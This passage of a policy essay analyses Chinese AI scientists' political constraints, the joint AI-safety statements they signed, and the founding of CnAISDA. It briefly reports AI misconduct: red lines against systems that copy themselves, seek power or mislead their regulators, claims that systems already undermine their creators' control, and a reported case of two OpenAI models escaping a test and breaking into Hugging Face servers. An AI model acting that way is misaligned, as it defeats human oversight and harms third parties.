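How much this changes a scientist's position is debatable. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian warns that officials can define security offences vaguely and adjust them easily. The immigration administration says the rules won't restrict normal activities, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), but Global Times is a state newspaper. In *841 号令深度解读*, an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, 宋 and 管 (2026) find that the regulation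 adds no general requirement to seek approval before leaving China. They are probably right about routine cases, but Chong is worried about exceptional ones, which a scientist deciding how bluntly to speak in London also has to consider.

### Travel advice to AI experts

Much less is documented about how officials treat AI experts in particular. On 28 February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), a Reuters summary, says the authorities feared that the experts would reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the United States might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. GZERO Media (2025) adds that this was a warning, not an official ban.

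In May 2026 Bloomberg reported stricter controls than earlier reports had described. Some leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval before any trip abroad (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, The Straits Times). Officials were reportedly choosing people by their importance to the country, as well as by seniority and employer. By late September they had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to another Bloomberg report (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, The Business Times, 2026).

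All of these accounts rely on unnamed sources. China's industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's requests for comment, and nobody has published a list of the people affected. But the reports are consistent with one another and with a public regulation that allows exit bans for technology leaks, so I think they are probably right in general, though the details are uncertain.

The new travel restrictions may affect university scientists less than the headlines suggest. Bloomberg notes that China has restricted travel by prominent college researchers for years. IDAIS has never met in the United States, so the 2025 warning would not have applied to any of its meetings. The new restrictions matter more for IDAIS's guests from industry. Zhipu's chief executive signed an IDAIS statement in Beijing, but someone in his position might now find it harder to travel to London to sign one.

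### Who would pay for an independent voice?

A scientist who loses official favour also needs somewhere else to work, and China has few independent organisations that could employ him. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, attributes much of this shortage to the rules on charity. Article 4 of the 2016 Charity Law now places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Donors can support education or health fairly easily but have little reason to fund a group that might criticise policy.

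Chinese charities also received less money, about $21 billion in 2023 compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies supplied 77 percent of Chinese giving, and a company that depends on official goodwill is unlikely to finance a controversial institute. Health and education received more than 60 percent of the money, while all scientific research received about 10 percent.

Foreign money cannot easily fill the funding gap. ChinaTalk cites Shawn Shieh, a researcher on Chinese civil society, who found that many Chinese non-profits used to get 80–90 percent of their funding from abroad, but got about that share from inside China in the years after the overseas NGO law. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250–600 million a year on AI safety. It thinks Beijing would be unlikely to let foreign donors fund much of this work in China, even if the government accepted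 the case for it.

The largest Chinese institutions working on AI safety belong to the state or depend on its backing, and none of them works mainly on safety. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, is a network of people who work for other institutions. Researchers in this system can do serious technical work, but they lack an employer that would keep paying them after a quarrel with the government.

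Concordia AI shows that an independent organisation can still operate. It is a social enterprise (a business with a public purpose) in Beijing that advises on AI safety and governance. It keeps a database of Chinese research on the safety of the most advanced models, and in 2025 it and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of such models. Its work is useful to Chinese companies and officials and does not require it to campaign against them. That is probably a large part of why it can operate, and it suggests that similar organisations would have to work in the same way to last.

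### Self-censorship and permitted warnings

Surveys give some evidence of how often people censor themselves, which cannot be inferred from rules and financial pressures alone. However, the best-known surveys did not sample Chinese AI scientists.

*Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) found that support for the regime among Chinese internet users was about 25 percentage points higher when they were asked directly than when it was measured with a list experiment. In a list experiment, one group sees several harmless statements and reports only how many it agrees with. A second group sees the same list plus a statement supporting the regime. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the added statement, without anyone having to reveal a personal answer. The respondents were ordinary citizens answering questions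 about the regime, so the gap may differ for professors discussing AI.

For *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2020), Greitens and Truex surveyed more than 500 scholars, mainly foreigners who study China. About 9 percent said that Chinese authorities had "taken them for tea", a euphemism for a warning interview, in the previous ten years, while about 70 percent agreed that self-censorship was a concern in their field. Chinese professors have more to lose than foreign visitors, so they are presumably at least as careful, but the survey cannot show this.

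*The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes a case at Tsinghua that gives a better idea of where the limits are. Lao Dongyan, a law professor there, criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019, and more recently warned that a proposed national internet ID would greatly expand the state's control over citizens. Authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and state media attacked her.

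Yet Wang notes that worries about other dangers of AI, such as scams and lost jobs, do appear in Chinese public debate, especially when people present them as a matter of responsible governance. Censors have also removed articles urging the government to allow foreign AI tools, and others warning that AI will lower the quality of creative work. Removing those warnings is hard to reconcile with tolerating complaints about jobs, so someone trying to stay within the limits could easily misjudge them.

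Chinese scientists seem to be allowed to discuss the danger that AI could escape human control, judging by Yao's speech at the World AI Conference and Tsinghua's publication of the London statement. ChinaTalk notes that Xi has also spoken about controlling AI risks at the same annual conference, so a scientist who raises the subject abroad is repeating, in stronger language, a concern Xi has already expressed.

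Lao's criticism was different because it named the Chinese state as the source of the danger. A Chinese scientist in London can probably say that advanced AI might kill everyone, but blaming China's own AI policy, however politely, would be much riskier.

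## What have Chinese scientists signed, and what do the texts leave out?

Since May 2023, senior Chinese AI scientists have signed at least eleven joint texts on the dangers of advanced AI. In the boldest, they asked for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can control it. They do not criticise the Chinese government in any of the eleven.

Some of these texts are open letters, and others are statements that participants wrote together at a meeting. Most people who sign an open letter did not help write it, so a signature suggests that they found the whole text acceptable. At a meeting, a scientist can have an awkward sentence removed before signing. An open letter is therefore often the better test of what a particular scientist will accept.

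### The open letters

The earliest open letter, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), is a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Jianyi Zhang signed it. Jianyi Zhang is a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, a college that belongs to the General Office of the Party's Central Committee, so working that close to the Party leadership evidently did not rule out signing.

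Yao and Xue are not on the Center for AI Safety's shorter list of leading signatories. Yao would probably be on it if he had signed, because it includes other Turing Award winners. Xue was less well known abroad in 2023, so his absence is weaker evidence that he did not sign.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* was more demanding, urging governments to agree on enforceable international red lines by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a non-profit, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Yao, Xue, Zhang and Zeng signed it, according to the campaign's French page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* (2025).

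The English text of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) lists "systematic human rights violations" among the risks of AI. The phrase is sensitive for a Chinese official, although the text doesn't link it to any country. The other signatories include Audrey Tang, whom the campaign describes as Taiwan's cyber ambassador, and the head of Reporters Without Borders. The Chinese signatories may not have known who else would sign, but their names were still on the page in 2026.

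The campaign's website also lists possible red lines, including bans on mass surveillance and on weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Xue's signature does not imply support for these examples, because the organisers write that their answers may not reflect every signatory's views and that the campaign does not endorse any specific red line.

A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Requiring public buy-in fits awkwardly with China's political system, which gives the public few ways to refuse.

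The Future of Life Institute's newsletter lists Yao and Peng Zhang, presumably the chief executive of Zhipu AI, among the signatories. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* (2025) names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Neither mentions Xue, but each names only a few of the many signatories.

How radical the demand is depends on how one reads its conditions. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell describing it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. But nobody knows when scientists would reach the required consensus, so a government that adopted the text would in practice stop this research indefinitely. Yao signed the text sixteen months after Xi's letter to him.

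### Who signed at the dialogues

Chinese participation in IDAIS grew, according to the signatory lists on a copy of its website. People from Chinese institutions made up 4 of the 19 signatories at Ditchley Park, 13 of 24 in Beijing, 11 of 31 in Venice and 15 of 32 in Shanghai. The numbers were highest at the two meetings in China, as one would expect when professors need permission to travel.

The Shanghai list includes two managers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. They signed with their job titles, which links the text to the Chinese government slightly more closely than a professor's signature does.

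Xue did not sign the first statement, in 2023. He signed the second, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from Beijing, and the third, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from Venice. Singer and colleagues also count him as a signatory of two of the first three. He signed again in Shanghai. For London, Tsinghua University's English report lists Yao and Zhang as signatories but not Xue, so his signature there is unconfirmed.

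Yao, Xue and Zhang also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the 2024 *Science* article on loss of control. All three sat on the steering committee for the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Xue and Zhang had also helped organise the 2025 edition.

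In the table, "Zhang" means Zhang Ya-Qin.

| Date | Text | Main Chinese names | Addressed to | Strongest demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety sentence | Zhang, Zeng Yi | Nobody in particular | Make the risk of extinction a global priority |
| October 2023 | CHAI text of the IDAIS statement, Ditchley Park | Yao, Zhang, Zeng, Zhang HongJiang | Governments and developers | Developers satisfy a regulator first, and spend at least a third of AI research money on safety |
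| March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | Yao, Xue, Zhang, Fu Ying, Zeng and eight others | Governments and developers | Make access to global markets depend on an international audit of a country's AI rules |
| May 2024 | *Science* article | Yao, Xue, Zhang, Gao Qiqi | Governments and companies | Governments stand ready to halt development |
| September 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng and seven others; lists disagree about Zhang | Mainly states | Developers prove a powerful model safe before deploying it |
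| April 2025 (meeting) | Singapore Consensus | Xue, Zhang | Researchers and funders | None; it sets research priorities |
| July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | Yao, Xue, Zhang, Fu and eleven others | Developers and the international community | Verifiable global red lines, with an international body to support them |
| September 2025 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Yao, Xue, Zhang, Zeng | Governments | An enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 |
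| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute statement | Yao, Zhang; Xue unconfirmed | Nobody in particular | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met |
| April 2026 | Tsinghua University text of the IDAIS statement, London | Yao, Zhang; Xue unconfirmed | Governments and developers | A legal compact that triggers testing and delays release |
| July 2026 | Singapore AI Safety Institute, second Singapore Consensus | Yao, Xue, Zhang, Zhou Bowen | Researchers, funders and policymakers | None; it sets research priorities |

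Zhang signed all eleven texts, or ten if he did not sign in Venice. Yao signed at least nine and Xue at least seven. If people who depended more on official access signed less, we would expect this order, since Zhang is a foreign citizen and Xue advises the government. But the differences are small, and invitations could explain them just as well, because Xue is a policy scholar and the organisers of the earliest texts mostly wanted computer scientists.

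### Beijing, Shanghai and London compared

In Beijing, the signatories listed five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
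- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

The signatories wanted governments to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above certain thresholds. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proof. Developers and government funders would each spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The 2023 signatories had made a similar demand.

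Under the most ambitious demand, a country's companies could lose access to foreign markets if an international audit found that its AI rules fell short of a global standard. Xue, a State Council counsellor, thus signed a text that would let foreigners inspect China's AI regulation and penalise China for its failings. The United States would have faced the same inspection, and neither government would probably have accepted it easily.

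By July 2025, the participants in Shanghai were more worried about what existing systems were doing. IDAIS quotes them as stating that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked that developers be required to evaluate their most advanced models rigorously, have testers attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release. They also asked the international community to agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, with a body to coordinate standards and checks. They wanted researchers to work out how to build systems that are safe from the start instead of adding safeguards later.

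The London statement of April 2026 is mostly about how people might misuse AI. The signatories expected groups or individuals with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. According to Tsinghua University's copy of the text, they asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds for when a model must be tested before release and when its release must be delayed. They also wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access, so that they could fix weaknesses before criminals found them. In biology, they wanted mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and official oversight modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

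Yao and Zhang accepted a demand that would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, although the text doesn't present it that way. The signatories thought delays particularly important for open-weight models, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, while the leading American developers keep most of their best models closed.

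The demands made in London were more practical than the earlier ones from Beijing and, in some respects, weaker. The London signatories set no minimum share of research spending and proposed no market penalties. They mentioned loss of control mainly as a later risk, for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning. They also described AI systems already doing work close to what the Beijing red line on cyberattacks was meant to rule out, but they proposed testing, restricted access and delay rather than withdrawing them.

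A worsening cyber threat could by itself explain much of this. AI-enabled crime is also easier for people from rival states to discuss. The texts alone do not show which mattered more.

The Chinese translation of the London statement differs slightly in emphasis. The English version recommends that countries develop "domestic capacity" to evaluate AI systems. The Chinese version uses *zizhu*, which means "one's own" or "independent" and is common in official language about technological self-reliance. A Chinese official could read the recommendation as supporting a policy Beijing already has.

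### What is missing

The next table covers the IDAIS statements and the three open letters. For Shanghai, it follows the organisers' own summary.

| Text | Governments named | Chip export controls | Military AI | China's own AI rules | Halt to development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | None | Absent | Absent; nuclear war is only a comparison | Absent | Absent |
| CHAI text, Ditchley Park 2023 | None | Absent | Absent | Absent | Only for developers who cannot satisfy a regulator |
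| IDAIS, Beijing 2024 | None | Absent | Not by name, but two red lines could cover it | Not by name, but subject to audit | Only for systems that would cross a red line |
| IDAIS, Venice 2024 | None | Absent; chips appear as a means of verification | Absent | Absent | States could require approval before further training |
| IDAIS, Shanghai 2025 | None | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | None | Absent | Only general threats to security | Absent | Absent |
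| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | None | Absent | Absent | Absent | Yes, for superintelligence, until two conditions are met |
| Tsinghua University text, London 2026 | US and China, as specially responsible for coordination | Absent | Absent | Absent | Delayed release only |

Western signatories had their own reasons for several of these omissions, so not all of them were necessarily concessions to secure Chinese participation.

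Export controls are the clearest omission. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Some Western signatories would have refused to sign a text that condemned the controls, and presumably nearly all the Chinese ones would have refused to sign one that supported them. Sam Bowman, who signed in both Venice and Shanghai, works for Anthropic, which has publicly supported the controls. The Beijing signatories came no closer to the subject than asking for measures against the spread of "the most dangerous technologies" and for broad access to AI's benefits. Supporters of the controls could be content with the first request, and Chinese critics with the second.

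The texts became narrower on military AI over time. The Beijing red lines on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks contain no exception for governments, so read literally they apply to armies too. In London, the signatories confined the threat to "non-state actors", a term defined differently in English and Chinese. The English definition includes individuals, criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities", while the Chinese term means actors without government authorisation. A private company that hacks foreign targets under a government contract could count as a non-state actor under the English definition, but hardly under the Chinese one.

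Neither version asks governments to limit their own AI-enabled cyberattacks. China, the United States and Britain all have offensive cyber forces, so they all have obvious reasons to prefer this omission. Western developers also work with the military. The red lines campaign's *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* mentions a $200 million contract between Anthropic and the American Department of War, whose restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance the company refused to remove.

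The statements also leave out China's own AI rules, and this omission is harder to blame on the Western side. Western participants could have asked whether Chinese regulators pay as much attention to loss of control as to political content. They may have kept quiet out of courtesy, or because they expected the Chinese participants to refuse to sign. The statements don't criticise American regulation either, but American scientists lose little by this because they can criticise it in a newspaper.

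The *Science* article goes further than most of the meeting statements. It calls on governments to be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying capabilities appear. It also lists automated warfare and pervasive surveillance among the dangers of AI. Yao, Xue and Zhang have therefore signed a warning about surveillance, though it concerned AI in general and not any particular state.

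The Singapore Consensus's companion report on AI agents (systems that can act on their own) does cover China's rules. For each of its ten principles, it sets out the governance context in places including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. So Chinese scientists can evidently help describe their country's regulation in a joint text, which is much safer than judging it.

The IDAIS statements also lack things that the Chinese government would have liked to see. The Beijing, Venice and London texts do not mention the United Nations, China's preferred forum, and contain none of the government's diplomatic slogans. When the Venice signatories praised progress between governments, they cited two AI summits outside the UN system. If the Chinese participants had been there only to present official policy, the texts would probably contain more of it.

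### When an institution signs

Two officers signed the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) on behalf of their organisations in February 2026, two months before the London meeting. One represented the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the other represented the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), which is close to China's foreign ministry.

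The two organisations made seven requests, mainly about preventing non-state actors from misusing biology. One was for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and the customers who place them, "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices". The London signatories asked for much the same, also building on national rules. On this point, the scientists went hardly any further than an association close to the Chinese state.

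The organisations were firmer than the scientists on mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. They reaffirmed that such organisms "should never be created". A complete ban was probably easier to agree on because neither country has an industry that makes these organisms. On AI, where both countries have large industries, the organisations asked only for investment in technical safeguards. They did not propose delaying the release of any model or mention loss of control.

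The *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* report comes from the World Internet Conference, an organisation that the Chinese government launched and hosts. Zeng reportedly co-led the report. One heading contains "a Community with a Shared Future for Humankind", one of Xi's main foreign-policy slogans, and another calls for a global system centred on the UN. Zeng also signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing and Venice, which contain neither the slogan nor that call. He evidently adapts his wording to the host, as many Western scientists do when they write for their own governments.

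Organisations as well as individuals signed on to the red lines campaign, including Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The first two have official backing, so their signatures represent more than a professor's private opinion, but they do not commit the Chinese government. The text also leaves the content of the red lines for later negotiation.

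### "In their individual capacities"

The Singapore Consensus notes that its contributors' views are "in their individual capacities" and do not necessarily reflect those of their employers. Under such a clause, Xue's name commits only him, not Tsinghua, the State Council or any committee on which he sits. The organisers print his employer mainly to identify him.

The clause is useful to Chinese institutions because an official can let a professor take part without endorsing what he signs. If the text proves embarrassing, the university can say it never endorsed it. The professor gets less protection, since the clause attributes the opinion to him and doesn't prevent his university or the Party from holding him to account. A foreign reader also can't tell from the clause whether anyone approved the text beforehand.

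The same clause covers contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, from Huawei and Alibaba, and from government bodies in India, Britain, Japan and South Korea, so it is not a special arrangement for people from China. An employee of an American company also needs a way to help write a text without binding the company. But employers differ in what they might do if they disliked the result.

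The IDAIS lists give most people's posts, but Fu Ying appears by name alone. The omission may be meant to stress that she speaks for herself, but several Western signatories also appear without a title, so it may mean nothing.

Chinese scientists had two kinds of role in the January 2025 edition of Bengio's International AI Safety Report. Yao and Zhang were senior advisers, chosen as experts. Zeng was the Chinese member of a panel whose members governments and international organisations had nominated. His place on the panel suggests that Beijing was content for him to take part, but it does not show that Beijing agreed with the findings. The report makes no policy recommendations, so none of the three was signing a demand.

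### Why a missing name proves little

A scientist's name can be missing because he refused to sign, but also because nobody invited him, he left early, his employer was slow to reply or someone left it off by mistake. Xue's name is missing from the 2023 IDAIS statement, for example, but nothing suggests that he was at Ditchley Park, and within five months he had signed a text with tougher demands.

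The signatory lists are not fully reliable. The copy of the IDAIS website omits Zhang from the Venice signatories, but another IDAIS page lists him as one. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (FAR.AI, 2024) names him as one of the meeting's four conveners, so the omission seems much more likely to be a clerical error than a refusal to sign.

Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the 2025 meeting, and IDAIS describes him as a prominent attendee. He is not on the copied list of signatories, though two researchers from his laboratory are. As the head of a state-backed laboratory, he may have thought it wiser to leave the signing to his staff, or he may have missed the final session. Ten months later, he was on the steering committee for the second Singapore Consensus, listed with his laboratory affiliation.

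## What can they achieve inside China?

The scientists' most visible success at home is an organisation that represents China in talks abroad. Party journals have also begun to print warnings similar to the scientists' own. But as far as outsiders can tell, no Chinese law yet requires companies to test their most advanced models for loss of control.

### How CnAISDA came about

The organisation is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer and colleagues traced its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. They credit its creation to a group of policy entrepreneurs, people who use their time and reputation to get an idea into policy when an opportunity arises. The group includes Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi. The interviews may exaggerate the group's role, since founders tend to remember their own efforts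 best, but the public record supports the main steps.

In November 2023, at the British AI summit at Bletchley Park, China signed a declaration that mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI systems. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes at the same summit. This created an opening for Chinese scientists who wanted a similar institute in China. They could now point to a foreign model, and the foreign institutes had no obvious Chinese counterpart.

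In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark spoke on a panel at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference, and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. Over the next few months, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutes, and websites appeared that purported to represent a Chinese AI safety institute.

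Zeng was one of the most active contenders. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and later led an institute for the city of Beijing. In a September speech at the United Nations, he showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This is a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA used when it launched five months later, so the idea of a network had probably won some support by September.

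CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event. CnAISDA brought together existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the government did not have to choose one over the others. Each kept its own staff and projects, but none gained authority over the rest.

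One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had little to do with AI. It belongs to the industry ministry, supports trade associations and does some work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative help, or to speak for industrial development among the many people who care about safety.

In June 2025, CnAISDA did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute had about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to exist only in English.

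Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry had given it. They thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. A foreigner who meets a CnAISDA expert therefore can't easily tell whether the expert is giving a ministry's view or a personal one.

### Why a voice abroad came before rules at home

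Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA does not itself test companies' models for dangerous capabilities, although some of its members do. These members' tests range from whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals to whether its answers harm China's national image. CnAISDA's design does not require companies to submit models or act on the results.

China already has binding rules for AI companies. It introduced rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on deepfakes in 2022, and since 2023 it has required providers of generative AI to carry out security assessments. These mainly cover politically sensitive content. The government could have made them cover loss of control too, without creating a new kind of regulation. It evidently did not consider that danger urgent enough, and it was already worried about burdening the industry. The final 2023 rules were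 less restrictive than the draft because leaders wanted AI to help the economy recover from the pandemic lockdowns.

An organisation that speaks abroad places no burden on companies. It also leaves the ministries' powers unchanged, whereas a testing duty would force them to settle which one enforces it. A strict rule was even less likely because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model a few weeks before the Paris launch. The premier and Xi both met its chief executive soon afterwards, and neither had much reason to slow the country's new champion.

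International summits also set deadlines, and domestic rulemaking had no comparable ones. If China wanted a counterpart to the other institutes at the Paris summit, it had to set one up by February 2025.

The founders fitted their language to each audience. The English name puts safety before development, and the Chinese name reverses the order. A document they shared in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reprint in both languages, also differs slightly between versions. The English text calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could endanger humanity. The Chinese text calls for early warning of such systems but does not mention thresholds, which are the part a regulator could enforce. This difference may only be due to loose translation.

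Fu defended Chinese industry even while promoting the new organisation. In an article about the launch, she disagreed with Bengio's warnings about open-source AI, arguing that open models may be easier to misuse but also make problems easier to find. The following year in London, Yao and Zhang moved closer to Bengio's position by signing the call to delay dangerous open-weight models.

International engagement has led to some voluntary promises by Chinese companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the developer Zhipu joined Western companies in promising to set risk thresholds for its models. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry later published its own commitments, which seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Companies may be embarrassed if they break these promises, but they aren't legally bound to keep them.

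According to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law, but had not passed one by December. The finished law will be a better measure of CnAISDA members' influence than another event abroad.

### Did their ideas reach official texts?

The clearest and oldest link between a signatory and an official text is the set of ethical norms that Xue's committee published in 2021, which called for AI to always remain under human control. As chair, Xue must have had some influence on the text. But the norms came out two years before the first IDAIS meeting, so the dialogues cannot have inspired them. The norms also set no penalties.

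The Party's most authoritative early statement came in July 2024 from the Third Plenum, a meeting of its Central Committee. The plenum's decision included a plan for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, a word that means both "safety" and "security", but did not specify the risks. The surrounding text dealt with matters such as pandemics and cybersecurity, and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

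Some readers nevertheless saw the scientists' concerns in the plan. Singer and colleagues note that a senior official in Jiangsu province followed up in *People's Daily* with a call for research on keeping general-purpose AI models controllable, which suggests that at least one official read the plan this way. But this is weak evidence that the scientists influenced its wording, because a government worried about deepfakes and hackers could have written the same sentence.

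In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership of about two dozen people, held a study session on AI. The official account warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues took this as a sign that the people behind CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership. The Paris document had called for early warning two months before, so the timing fits. But warning and emergency response are stock terms in Chinese disaster management, and most of the session concerned technological self-reliance. The leaders also chose Zheng Nanning, an engineer at Xi'an Jiaotong University, rather than Yao, Xue or Zeng to give the lecture.

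The *AI Safety Governance Framework* is a better case for influence. China's cybersecurity standards committee first issued it in September 2024, revised it the next year, and released version 3.0 in September 2026. Six months before the first version, the signatories in Beijing had drawn red lines against AI systems that copy themselves or seek power. The first version warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from people, and the second made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

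People who write technical standards rely on outside experts more than Politburo members do, and they need wording precise enough to use. Scientists who had just negotiated such wording were well placed to supply it, although the drafters could have found the same fears in years of foreign research. The framework is also guidance, which made it easier to influence than a law.

In January 2026, *People's Daily*, the CPC Central Committee's newspaper, published a conversation with Zeng about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. This shows that an IDAIS signatory could reach a very large official audience, but not that any leader took his advice.

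In July Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, saying that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable and, like a fine horse, run both fast and steadily. Two days later, a commentator explained the remark on the website of *Qiushi*, the CPC Central Committee's theory journal. The commentator listed biased algorithms, misuse of data and people trapped in narrow sources of information as risks, but not AI escaping control. The concrete promises, 5,000 training places for developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 of them, are useful but do nothing to restrain Chinese developers.

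Five days after that commentary, the same website published a piece directly about loss of control. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped the limits of a cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The commentator for the CPC Central Committee's journal concluded that loss of control was no longer science fiction and that more and more people considered it a real risk. He cited Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, along with the sceptical view of the AI scientist Yann LeCun, but no Chinese scientists.

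The omission suggests that the break-in was a more important cause than years of Chinese signatures. But the commentator also used the break-in to criticise the American approach to regulation, so he had another reason to take the danger seriously. The Chinese hosts may still have helped indirectly. He quoted Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely, which Hinton gave at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Hinton was also in Shanghai that week for the IDAIS meeting.

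*Qiushi* went further in an essay published on about 16 November, which warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The warning is close in substance to what Yao told the Shanghai conference in 2024.

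The essay did not call for a slowdown, though, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy. The journal may have published it then because of the Hugging Face break-in four months earlier or Xi's meeting with President Trump in Shenzhen a few days later. The scientists may have influenced its content more than its timing, because they had spent years making the idea familiar and respectable in Chinese.

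Some official warnings about AI have little to do with the scientists' concerns. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's "political security, institutional security and ideological security". He saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and rivalry, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). He worried about deepfakes, propaganda and foreign intelligence agencies. His remedy was more Party control over AI, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026).

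Chen and the IDAIS signatories both worry about cyberattacks, and the security ministry has far more power than any professor. A rule that both the ministry and the scientists want therefore has a good chance of being adopted. On risks that do not threaten the Party, the scientists have to find support elsewhere.

### The experts who disagree

Leaders can also turn to eminent scientists who think such warnings should not hold the industry back. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and belongs to a national strategic advisory committee on AI. The Politburo chose him to lecture at its first study session on AI, in 2018, so his access to the leadership is at least as good as Yao's.

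Around the start of December 2026, Gao spoke at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The heads of the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI had recently called for slower AI development. "Development is paramount," Gao said, according to Free Press Journal, citing a report in the *South China Morning Post*. He did not want regulators to curb progress over any single worry, and thought they should focus on making AI systems trustworthy.

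Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to letting powerful people with vested interests decide how fast AI develops. He has a point, since a company that leads the field may gain if everyone slows down, while a country that is behind loses its chance to catch up. Gong also rejected the idea that AI is an uncontrollable natural force and compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation.

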